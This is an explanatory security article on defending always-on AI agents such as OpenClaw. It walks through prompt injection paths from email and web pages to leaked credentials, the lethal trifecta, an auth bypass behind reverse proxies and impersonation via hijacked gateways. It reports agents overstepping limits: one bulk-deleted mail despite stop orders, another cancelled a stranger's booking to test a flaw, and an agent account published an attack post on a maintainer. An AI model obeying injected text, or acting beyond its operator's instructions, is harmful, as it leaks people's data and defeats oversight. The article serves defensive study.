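# Securing AI agents that hold credentials, read messages and run commands

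## What these agents are and how a message becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools and act without a person approving each step. Some agents run all the time. They stay connected to mail and chat, keep passwords and access tokens for the accounts they work with, and can send messages and run commands on a computer. Securing such an agent means controlling who can give it instructions, what it can access and what it can send out. This is difficult because the agent takes instructions in ordinary language, and text from strangers arrives through the same channels.

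OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is the best documented example because anyone can read its code, manual and change history. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025.

OpenClaw is one of a kind of AI agent that some programmers now call "Claws". Simon Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, describes these as agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and both follow direct instructions and schedule tasks. A chatbot, by contrast, acts only when someone types to it. OpenClaw's developers gave two examples when they announced version 2.0 in August 2026. In one, the agent watches an inbox for mail from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. In the other, a brother asks by iMessage which iPad the family bought for their father. The operator (the person who set up the agent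 and whose orders it is meant to follow) tells the agent to find the answer and send it to the brother, and the agent does both.

The second job needs a private mailbox, a message from somebody else and a way to send text out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

### The path of one message

Suppose the operator sends the iPad request by Telegram, which is one of the agent's channels, the messaging services through which it receives and sends messages. The message arrives at the gateway, a program that runs all the time and connects the channels, the model, the tools and the stored secrets. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one long-lived process per machine that holds all the messaging connections: WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat. The operator's control programs (a Mac app, a command line, a web page) connect to the same process,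 which by default accepts control connections only from the machine it runs on. Phones and other computers can join as "nodes", which give the agent access to functions such as the camera, screen recording and location.

The gateway first checks the sender. Under the default setting for direct messages, an unknown person who writes to the agent gets a short code, and the gateway ignores that person until the operator approves the code. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis*, the codes expire after an hour and no more than three requests can wait on one channel. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* strongly recommends an allowlist, a list of the only senders permitted, for every channel. These checks cover only the account that sent a message, not text that an approved sender forwards or the mail and web pages that the agent opens later.

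The software then assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives for one call. It has to supply everything each time because a language model keeps nothing between calls. OpenClaw starts with a set of plain text files from the agent's working folder. `AGENTS.md` holds operating instructions, `SOUL.md` the persona and its limits, `IDENTITY.md` the agent's name, `USER.md` a description of the operator, and `MEMORY.md` whatever the agent has recorded for the long term. These are the agent's memory files, which it keeps between sessions and loads into the context. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* notes that the agent can read, edit and extend any of them. This makes the agent adaptable, but it also means that a bad instruction can stay in the files after the conversation in which it arrived has ended.

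OpenClaw adds information about the agent's skills to the context. A skill is an installable folder of instructions and code that teaches the agent a task. Skills can be in several places, and skills in the agent's working folder take precedence over those that come with the program. The conversation so far and the new message complete the context.

The gateway then sends the context to a model, usually on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The model only returns text. If the text contains a tool request in a set format, OpenClaw runs the tool. When Willison asked his installation in February 2026 what tools it had, the list included reading, writing and editing files, running shell commands (commands typed to the operating system), searching the web, fetching pages and controlling a browser. For the iPad request, the first tool call might be a shell command that searches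 the mailbox for a receipt.

OpenClaw adds the search result, including the text of the matching emails, to the context and calls the model again. This time the output may be a request to send the brother an iMessage. The loop continues until the model produces an answer with no tool call, which the gateway delivers to the operator on Telegram. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the steps as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence (saving the session). freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* divides the same process into seven stages.

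Unless the operator has set up approvals, the agent acts without waiting for a person, and the operator may learn of an action only from the agent's reply. Willison quotes one such reply from August 2026, from an OpenClaw agent that had been working on an Australian gym-booking website. The agent reported that the site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this on the first person on the waiting list and the cancellation had gone through, so its operator had already moved from fourth place to third.

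An agent may keep working after a new message arrives. According to OpenClaw's developers, the current design adds the message to the run in progress by default. Tools that have already started keep running, but the software can skip steps that are still waiting. It then places the new message after the tool results for the model's next call. An operator who wants new messages to abort the run has to choose a different queue setting.

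### Where the credentials sit

A credential is a secret that proves the right to use an account or service, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a chat session. The iPad request uses several, including a token for the Telegram bot, a key for the model and a login for the mailbox. Chat sessions are easy to overlook. According to freeCodeCamp, OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp through the linked devices feature, which people also use to open WhatsApp in a browser. Anyone who copies that session can act as the linked account without the password.

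OpenClaw stores these secrets on the gateway's machine, in a credentials folder, in its configuration and in a separate file of model logins for each agent. The Cloud Security Alliance rated their storage in unencrypted files a critical threat. Most of the secrets do not have to reach the model. To fetch mail, for example, the gateway or the tool sends the token to the mail service and passes only the mail to the model. But this separation can fail, because a shell command that runs with the operator's rights can read the operator's files, including the secrets, unless something confines it.

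OpenClaw 2.0 brings credentials in earlier. Its first-time setup starts from what is already on the computer, which OpenClaw's developers say includes existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models. This saves new users configuration time, but a new agent may have working credentials before its operator has listed the ones it should hold.

OpenClaw's *Security* assumes that each gateway has one trusted operator or one group of people who trust each other. It calls for separate gateways and credentials for people who might act against one another, ideally under different user accounts or on different machines. Anyone who can direct the agent can therefore use what the gateway holds, and the software is not guaranteed to keep one user's secrets from another.

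### When the agent acts unprompted

For most of its first year, OpenClaw had a "heartbeat", a timer that woke the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with certain Anthropic logins. Each time, the software sent the model a fixed prompt. According to OpenClaw's April 2026 manual, it sent this prompt as a user message, the same form in which the operator's own words arrive. The prompt included an instruction to read a checklist named `HEARTBEAT.md` and "follow it strictly". A typical checklist included a quick check of the inboxes for anything urgent. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a code word and the software discarded the reply.

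The checklist was an ordinary file in the agent's folder, and the agent could rewrite it on request. Any text added to the file would reach the model along with a standing instruction to follow it.

By November 2026 the project had retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how all recurring work now runs as ordinary automation jobs, each with its own schedule, prompt, model and delivery settings. First setup still creates one job, the "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation, once the agent is idle, and reports to the operator by direct message. The operator can edit or delete this job, and OpenClaw does not recreate it after deletion. Each job can also carry a private note, the "scratch", which is included in the prompt and which the agent can update while the job runs. A background command can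 also trigger another run when it finishes, without a timer.

Scheduled work matters for security because each run starts without a person asking for it. An email that arrives at 3:00 a.m. may be in the model's context by 3:30. The sender does not need to be on any allowlist for messaging the agent, because the agent fetches the mail itself.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell how much an agent does without orders. In February 2026 an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the account published a blog post attacking him by name. Willison thought it plausible that the agent had done this on its own, but said an operator could just as easily have told it to.

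### Orders and data in one stream

A language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words, and uses that sequence to compute what should come next. Markers in the sequence label which parts are system instructions, user messages and tool output. Developers train models to give some of these parts more weight than others. But the model has no separate input for instructions, so the labels arrive in the same sequence as everything else, and training makes a response more or less likely without ruling it out.

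In OpenClaw, that one sequence can hold text by a good many authors:

| Text in the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and memory files | The operator, and the agent itself |
| Skills | Whoever published the skill, and anyone who can edit its folder |
| Conversation and new messages | Anyone who passes the sender check |
| Prompts and notes of scheduled jobs | The operator, and in part the agent |
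| Results of tools | Whoever wrote the email, web page or document that the tool fetched |

The last row is the broadest. In the iPad example, the search for a receipt may also return a message from an outsider, someone who can get text to the agent but has no authority over it. If that message contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may produce a tool call to carry it out. This is called prompt injection, and it happens when the model treats text in the content the agent reads as an instruction. The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, so the defences have to be outside the model, limiting what the agent may read and what it may do afterwards.

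The same property can make an agent disregard its operator's orders even when there is no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue told her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit, and the shortened version omitted her instruction. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. In the exchange Willison reproduces, she told it to stop three times in three minutes, but it continued until she ran to the computer.

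Yue's restriction was a sentence in the context, so it applied only while that sentence remained there. A restriction in the software would have stayed in force. OpenClaw's developers make the same distinction. The notes on tools in `AGENTS.md` are guidance on how the operator wants tools used, but only a separate tool policy determines which tools exist. Anyone who reviews such an agent should check whether each rule is text in the context or a restriction in the software.

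### From a WhatsApp relay to version 2.0

OpenClaw began as "Warelay", a command-line relay for WhatsApp. Willison traced its names through the project's change history, which starts with an entry for Warelay on 24 November 2025. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December, and by 19 December the project was describing it as a personal AI assistant. It was renamed Clawdbot in early January. On 27 January 2026, after Anthropic complained that this name was too close to its Claude trademark, Steinberger changed it to Moltbot, and three days later to OpenClaw. Guides and warnings from that winter use all of the later names for the same program.

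The project grew quickly, from over 114,000 stars on GitHub (bookmarks for projects that programmers like) at two months old to 196,000 by mid-February. By then it also had 10,000 recorded changes from 600 contributors. That month Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would pass to an independent foundation. In *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*, he wrote that his next aim was an agent "that even my mum can use", and acknowledged that this would take much more thought about safety. In March, Chinese authorities moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw at banks and state agencies.

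OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. Its developers counted 933 contributors and over 16,000 merged sets of changes, roughly half of all those the project had ever accepted. The release changed nearly everything an operator might have secured. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists installation, the browser interface, memory, skills, automations, plugins, security and collaboration. The main collaborative feature, shared cloud sessions, lets a second person join an agent's work or take it over with the context intact. This suits colleagues who trust each other, but it makes security depend more on the assumption that everyone using a gateway does.

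OpenClaw's development has not slowed. A further release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), added features including discovery of installed skills and full backups. The project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0, so a statement about its defaults is of little use without a version number or date.

### Assistants that a vendor hosts

Many people will first use this kind of software at work. Microsoft 365 Copilot operates inside Teams, Outlook and Word, and Slack has its own AI assistant. The vendor runs the equivalent of the gateway on its servers, and the employer's administrators decide who may use the assistant and which sources it can search. The assistant generally works within the permissions of the employee using it. Administrators and employees therefore share the operator's role, with administrators setting the limits and employees giving the instructions.

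That removes some of the problems above, because an employee has no gateway to leave open on a laptop and no folder of tokens to protect. Others remain, because a shared channel or a supplier's document still puts an outsider's words into the model's context.

In IBM's *OpenClaw*, early in 2026, IBM researcher Kaoutar El Maghraoui compared two designs for agents. In one, a single provider controls the model, the memory, the tools and the security around them. The other is OpenClaw, a loose, open layer that becomes very powerful once it has full access to a system. She thought the risk was lower for personal use, especially on a separate device, than at work.

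By late 2026 the two designs had become more similar. OpenAI's "dots", xAI's Grok Bot and Meta's Muse are always-on assistants from large vendors. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that since November users have been able to connect one dot to several personal computers and choose which one it uses for each task.

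## Mapping what one agent can reach, and why the combination is dangerous

The person responsible for an agent should first list who can get text to it, what it can read or use, and how data can leave, whether a vendor hosts the agent or it runs on a laptop. OpenClaw's security manual similarly recommends that operators decide who can talk to the agent, where it may act and what it can touch, and that they start with the smallest access that still works.

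A source here is any person or place from which an outsider's text may reach the model. People who can message the agent obviously count. The manual also lists search results, web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs, which the sender check does not cover. Group chat members are easy to overlook. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's allowlists controlled who could trigger the agent, but by default the model still received quoted replies and thread history from people who were not on them, so everyone who could post in such a thread was a source.

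A store is any private data the agent can read, or any credential it can use. Operators tend to remember the mailbox and the documents, but they may forget the transcripts of earlier sessions, which OpenClaw keeps on disk as ordinary files, and the websites where the agent's browser is logged in.

An outlet is any way data can leave the agent's environment. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, called the possibilities "almost limitless". A web address can contain extra text, and whoever runs the server can read that text when the request arrives. A tool that only loads images can therefore send out data, and so can a link the agent shows the operator, if the operator clicks it.

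### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and they could name a file where the compiler would write debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare on how customers used the programming language. It wrote these to a file in its own directory, where Tymshare had given it permission to write.

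The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because customers sometimes had good reasons to send output to another directory, and a rule protecting the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more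 than two.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not designate it as the output file.

An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, since it holds the operator's credentials while working on text from people who have none. But *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that in the classic case it is unclear whom the program is serving, while for an agent it is unclear what the operator intended. Suppose the operator asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to open a second address. Opening it may be part of the job or part of an attack. Capabilities could keep the agent away from files the job does not need, but they would do less to prevent misuse of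 a mail account that the job does need.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, described language models as "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argued that developers can fix a classic confused deputy but can only reduce the risk in a language model. In the worst case, the attacker effectively has direct access to the agent's tools. For each tool or login on the map, a reviewer can therefore ask what a stranger could do with it.

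### The lethal trifecta

Willison's lethal trifecta deals specifically with data theft. It is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Any one of these is tolerable alone, and even two together do not give an outsider a complete route to the data.

Suppose an agent can read private files and send email, but never receives anything an outsider wrote. It can still make mistakes, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox, but an outsider cannot direct it. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and posts to a chat, but has no access to private data, may repeat a falsehood but has no secrets to reveal. If an agent reads both private files and strangers' mail but cannot send anything out, an attacker may corrupt the agent's summary but will not receive the files.

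One tool can supply all three ingredients. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for attaching tools to language models. The connector could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also read private code and create pull requests, which are proposed changes that can make that code public.

By June 2025 Willison had seen this kind of theft demonstrated against products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Amazon Q and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which the data left. That option is less useful to people who assemble their own agents, because the supplier of a mail tool cannot know that the operator will later add a web browser. Two tools that are reasonable separately may complete the trifecta together. Willison advises these users to avoid the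 combination entirely, and Meta's later Rule of Two sets a related limit on what designers may combine.

The trifecta does not cover sabotage, which needs no outlet for private data. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* (2026) points out that one hostile email can cause an agent with full rights over a mailbox to delete important mail or send damaging messages. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a process can reach, does not prevent this if the agent's job requires using the mailbox. The map should therefore also mark every tool that can change or delete something.

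### An example assistant and its 60 paths

An assistant might answer customers and arrange meetings for a small company. It would have ordinary workplace access, plus a key to the company's rented cloud servers so it can fetch reports.

| Sources outsiders can write to | Stores | Outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Mailbox | Email |
| Shared chat workspace | Files | Chat posts |
| Direct messages | Calendar | Web requests |
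| Web pages | Customer database | |
| | Cloud key | |

A leak needs one item from each column. Outside text arrives through a source, the agent reads a store, and the data leaves through an outlet. Multiplying 4 sources by 5 stores and 3 outlets gives 60 paths from an outsider's text to leaked data. In one, an email that looks like a quote request leads the agent to look up other customers in the database and include their details in its reply. In another, a supplier's web page leads the agent to put the cloud key into a web request.

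Multiplying the columns assumes that any source can lead to any store and any outlet. That would be too pessimistic for ordinary software, where engineers can use taint analysis to mark data from an untrusted source and follow it through the program. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why this method does not transfer directly to agents. A model may paraphrase, summarise or translate the outside text, leaving no exact copy to follow. The text can also affect what happens without any of it appearing in the result, for example if the agent calls a tool only when an email contains the word "urgent".

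Agents also do little to keep the columns separate. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, including two designed for tighter security. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. A reviewer should assume that a path is open unless something outside the model blocks it.

An account can appear in more than one column. Email appears in all three because outsiders can write to the inbox, the mailbox holds private messages and the agent can send replies. An agent with only a mail account therefore gives an attacker a complete path to steal data. Willison's example is an email that asks an assistant to forward the operator's password reset messages and then delete them.

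Taking away the calendar removes 12 of the 60 paths, and taking away web requests removes 20. But an attacker needs only one path that works. Pirch and colleagues point out that if network controls restrict the browser but not email or shell commands, an attacker can use those instead. The total reaches zero only if one whole column is empty.

### What the number leaves out

Some of the 60 paths are more likely than others. Anyone who knows the company's address can write to the inbox, while a direct message has to pass the sender check. An outsider needs an account or a guest invitation to post in the shared workspace, and a hostile web page has no effect until the assistant opens it. The operator's request can also affect the likelihood. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing when the user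 had asked for broad research into that day's mail.

The paths also differ in how much damage they could cause. A leaked calendar shows where people will be, which may be embarrassing or worse. A leaked cloud key could give a stranger access to the company's servers and the data and programs on them. The mailbox is also more serious than it looks, because other services send password resets to it. Three of the 60 paths connect the inbox to the cloud key, one through each outlet, and it makes sense to deal with those first.

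The total also depends on the lists being complete, and a shell makes them hard to complete. A shell command can read the operator's files and start other programs that use the network. Suppose adding a shell to the example exposes three more stores (browser cookies, old session transcripts and another program's saved login) and one more outlet (file transfer). The number of paths rises to 4 × 8 × 4 = 128, and the operator may not have thought of any of the additions.

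Access to files can have the same effect without a shell. Snyk reports a test by its researcher Luca Beurer-Kellner, who emailed his own agent from a different address while claiming to be himself. He asked for details of the agent's configuration file, which can contain API keys and the token for the gateway. The agent asked him whether to respond, then sent the details. Snyk, which sells security products for agents, says the test used settings tuned to make the agent eager. Still, an operator who had listed only the mailbox, calendar and documents as within the agent's reach would have missed the configuration file.

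### What changes when the agent never stops

An assistant that someone opens for only ten minutes can already have all 60 paths. Running it continuously gives an attacker more time, including nights, when nobody is there to notice a strange reply. OpenClaw also has a tool that lets the agent create scheduled jobs that keep running after the original chat ends, so one successful injection could become a recurring task. The manual advises operators to deny this tool to any agent that handles untrusted content.

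Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) treats persistent memory as a fourth capability that amplifies the trifecta. An attacker could send several fragments that look harmless separately, wait for the agent to save them, and rely on the agent to combine them later. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, reports no test of this scenario, though the scenario fits the way OpenClaw reloads its memory files. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, also note that the effects of poisoned memory can last long after its source has disappeared.

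Memory lets the three ingredients combine even if the agent gets them at different times. It is not strictly a fourth ingredient, since data can leak without it. The agent might read a hostile web page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and save a note about it. On Thursday it opens the customer database with that note in its context. A reviewer who looked only at Thursday's sources would find nothing from an outsider. For an agent with memory, the list of sources has to include those it read in the past, even if the operator has since disconnected them.

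Standing sessions also keep the stores open. A person logging in to a bank or a customer database usually has to complete a step such as typing a password or confirming on a phone, which gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong. An agent with a valid token or a logged-in browser skips this step. OpenClaw's manual recommends a separate browser profile and separate accounts for a company agent, and warns against signing it in to personal Apple or Google accounts or a personal password manager, which would give it access to stores unrelated to its work.

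### Would a human assistant be any safer?

Companies already give this kind of access to people. A human assistant reads the boss's mail, keeps the calendar, looks up customers and replies to strangers. Counting the same way gives 60 paths through that person, and most employers accept the risk.

OpenAI uses a similar comparison to design its defences. Its example is a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to that worker, so the employer caps refunds and flags suspicious emails instead of relying on the worker to detect every lie. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would need, and then building those.

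This is a good argument for limits, but it does not show that the agent is as safe as the person. One difference is that agents, as Snyk observes, decide and act faster than people can review them. A human assistant who falls for a trick generally takes one step at a time, and a colleague may notice before they finish. The example assistant could search all five of its stores and send off the results in a single run.

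Accountability also works differently for agents. An employee who gives away the customer list may lose the job, and knowing this is a reason to be careful. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan describe a wider set of social defences in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). People remember who has cheated them, and guilt and gratitude affect how they treat others. They argue that language models do not learn such defences from repeated dealings. The threat of dismissal does not deter a program either, so the operator has to answer for what it does. One advantage of an agent is that its transcripts can record every message and tool call, much more than a person would remember, although they may still not show which sentence caused an action.

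The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to hand over the cash in the drawer. Almost any worker would refuse, and an unsure one could stop and ask the manager. Schneier and Raghavan argue that a language model lacks this reflex to pause and tends to decide for itself. They consider current models "far more gullible than people" and say the models fall for flattery or false urgency that would not fool a child.

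People do fall for elaborate tricks, though. Schneier and Raghavan recall a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. They also say that nobody knows how much of the models' weakness is inherent and how much comes from training. Two months later, OpenAI said that most attacks it knew of against ChatGPT failed because the model refused. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human.

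That is a forecast, and OpenAI has also been cautious about it. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, much like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading, and reports that OpenAI wants users to be able to trust an agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

Better judgement would make each path less likely to succeed but wouldn't remove any of them. A person doing the example assistant's job would need the mailbox, the calendar and probably the customer database, but few employers would also give them the key to the company's servers just to fetch a report.

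## Closing the control interface, and what an intruder can do in the operator's name

All 60 paths through the example assistant begin with an outsider whose text leads the model to act. An intruder who gets into the gateway's control interface can give the agent orders directly. This interface is the web page where the operator chats with the agent, reads old conversations and changes settings. In January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of these pages on the public internet.

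### How strangers came to look local

The researcher was Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, who tests companies' systems by breaking into them at their request. He used Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. Rekt News reports that he searched for "Clawdbot Control", the page's title when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, and got hundreds of results within seconds. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, dates the finding to 25 January.

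The fault was in how the gateway recognised its operator. A computer can open a network connection to itself through an address called localhost or loopback, usually 127.0.0.1. OpenClaw approved these connections automatically, treating anyone using the machine as the operator. But some operators had set up a reverse proxy to reach the gateway from elsewhere. A reverse proxy is a program that receives web traffic and passes it to another program, often on the same machine.

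According to Breached.Company, a visitor from the internet in that arrangement connected to the proxy, which then opened its own connection to the gateway from 127.0.0.1. Proxies normally add a header with the visitor's real address, but the gateway ignored it unless the operator had listed the proxy in the `trustedProxies` setting. That list was empty by default, so every visitor looked local.

O'Reilly himself wrote the patch, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (2026), with Steinberger as co-author. It changed how the gateway decides whether a connection is local. If a request carries a proxy header and the proxy is not on the list, the gateway no longer treats the request as local. If the operator has also set no password or token, the gateway refuses it. The patch still relied on the proxy to add one of two headers, so a request through a proxy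 that added neither would still have looked local.

Other parts of the code made similar assumptions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes a fault in OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, a bridge to iMessage. OpenClaw accepted any request from a loopback address without checking the password, so an outsider who could reach the proxy could insert fake incoming messages. In March, GitLab's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026) reported that a visitor could forge a loopback address inside the forwarding header, even when the operator had set `trustedProxies`. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* describes another variant, which the project fixed in version 2026.5.18. An operator who installed only the January patch was therefore still exposed to later variants of the problem.

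Krebs on Security (2026) quotes O'Reilly's warning that outsiders could use an open interface to read the agent's complete configuration file, including its API keys, bot tokens, signing keys and OAuth secrets (credentials that let one service act on an account at another). They could also download months of private messages and attachments from every connected service. AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), a summary of O'Reilly's post of the same name, adds that they could run commands on the owner's behalf. According to MITRE, O'Reilly typed requests into an agent's chat page and obtained root access (full administrative control) inside the container where the agent ran. A container is a common form of sandbox, so this did not automatically give him control of the rest of the machine.

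### Writing to contacts as the operator

Stolen keys are a familiar problem. Control of the agent's conversations is less familiar, and it affects people who have never installed an agent.

If the agent uses the operator's own WhatsApp or Slack account, an intruder can message the operator's contacts from that account. The messages appear in the existing threads, below years of genuine ones, without the unknown number or misspelt address that people have learned to look for. The intruder can also read the history first and mention the right names and plans. In the iPad example, the brother has just received a correct answer about their father's iPad. If the next message asks him to pay for a repair, nothing on his screen will show that an intruder sent it. He could check by phoning the operator, because the call would not go through the agent.

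An intruder can also insert a message into an ongoing conversation. Suppose a supplier asks the operator which account to use for a refund. If the intruder answers a minute later, the reply looks like part of the exchange, and the supplier has no reason to question it. The intruder can do the same in the operator's conversation with the agent, where the message would look like an order from the operator. Even if the agent doesn't act on the message at first, the text stays in its context.

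The operator may not notice any of this, because the intruder can filter out messages and alter replies before the operator sees them. O'Reilly described this as control of "the agent's perception layer". Someone who reads messages only through the agent's summaries would miss a bank's fraud warning, or a reply from the brother asking whether the request for money was real, if the intruder removed it. The original messages may still be in WhatsApp or the mailbox, so an operator who suspects something should check there instead of asking the agent.

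An intruder on the gateway can read messages and write replies despite end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt a message on the sender's device and decrypt it on the recipient's, so the company that carries it cannot read it. But an agent on a linked account is one of those devices. The gateway has to decrypt each message before it can pass the text to a model, and it encrypts a reply only after the text is written, so the intruder can get at both while they are unencrypted. Rekt News makes a similar point about Signal, whose encryption does not help once a stranger can read the credential that pairs a new device with the account.

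O'Reilly demonstrated the access but described impersonation and altered messages only as things an attacker could do. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of MITRE's catalogue entry, labels the case an "exercise". The evidence that attackers were looking for such gateways is better. For *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) set up a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks, to imitate an OpenClaw gateway on its usual port. The first probes arrived within minutes. Exploits that used the gateway's own protocol followed within hours, so at least some attackers had recognized what the decoy was imitating.

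SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* notes that successful abuse can blend into normal activity because the agent's actions look legitimate. For example, if an agent sends 50 messages a day for its operator, an intruder's message could be hard to spot among them.

### What the exposure counts measured

Published counts of exposed gateways range from about 900 to more than 220,000, but they are hard to compare because "exposed" has several meanings. Penligent, a security vendor, distinguishes between gateways that respond on the network, control panels with weak or missing access controls, and installations that appear to have a known vulnerability. A gateway that responds but requires a strong token belongs only to the first group.

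The smallest figures date from the days after O'Reilly's search. HKU's security alert, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, gives "900+ unauthenticated instances". Rekt News cites a researcher known as Raiders for a range of 900 to 1,900 unsecured dashboards. Breached.Company counted over 1,100 gateways but found authentication on many of them, so the panels in the early searches may not all have been open.

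Larger counts came from companies that scan the whole internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked the program's spread in the last week of January. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* searched for the page's title and claw-shaped icon, and its results fed a public dashboard that updated every 15 minutes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported an early count from this research on 9 February. The Register reported a much higher count in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. According to Penligent, the website Hackmag later claimed the dashboard's count had passed 220,000. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reported a later Censys count.

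| Count | Date in 2026 | Origin | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 21,000 | Late January | Censys | Instances visible from the internet, up from about 1,000 in under a week |
| Over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, according to Penligent | Instances observed over the whole period |
| 28,663 | 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in SiliconANGLE | Internet addresses with a control panel |
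| 42,900 | February | SecurityScorecard | The same measure, after an update |
| Over 135,000 | February | SecurityScorecard, in The Register | Exposed instances at the time of writing |
| 63,070 | 31 March | Censys, in CyberDesserts | Live instances that responded to a probe |

SecurityScorecard also flagged 15,200 installations, 35.4% of the 42,900 addresses, as apparently vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on the machine. The 135,000 figure came from a different reading of the dashboard, so dividing 15,200 by 135,000 to get 11% does not give a measured rate.

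The 15,200 figure is also not a count of machines that a stranger could take over immediately. SecurityScorecard names three published vulnerabilities, all of which the project had fixed on 29 January. The one it describes as remote code execution requires the operator to click a malicious link, which gives the attacker the operator's token. SecurityScorecard inferred that most installations lacked the fixes partly because 78% still had one of the program's two older names in their page titles. Those titles are reasonable evidence of old software, but they don't confirm that any particular machine was vulnerable.

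SecurityScorecard also links 53,300 exposed instances to earlier breaches, although it counts only 42,900 addresses in all. One address can host several instances, which might account for the difference, but the company does not explain it. A link to a breach means only that the organisation hosting the instance appears in breach records. In *OpenClaw fka ClawdBot Moltbot*, Defenders Initiative doubts the dashboard's accuracy and suspects that it mislabels whatever it is tracking.

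The trend in exposed machines is clearer than the total. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard said scans for a vulnerability usually find the most machines on the first day, then fewer as people install the fix. For OpenClaw the number rose, because new users arrived faster than existing ones closed their gateways. By the end of March, CyberDesserts reported a sharp fall from the February peak and said repeated security warnings were one likely reason. It added that most of the remaining hosts also had remote login open and about half ran a web server, so the agent was often one of several ways in. The March count is five months older than version 2.0, so it does not measure how many current installations are exposed.

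### Moltbook's open database

Counts of gateways don't include credentials that leak from a service the agent uses. The best-known case is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had an OpenClaw agent build it and said he wrote none of the code himself. Krebs on Security reports that over 1.5 million agents registered on the site in less than a week.

In early February 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported that outsiders could read and change Moltbook's database. It held the tokens agents used to log in to the site, so a stranger could post under any agent's name. Even a fully closed gateway did not protect an operator against this, because the token was stored in Moltbook's database.

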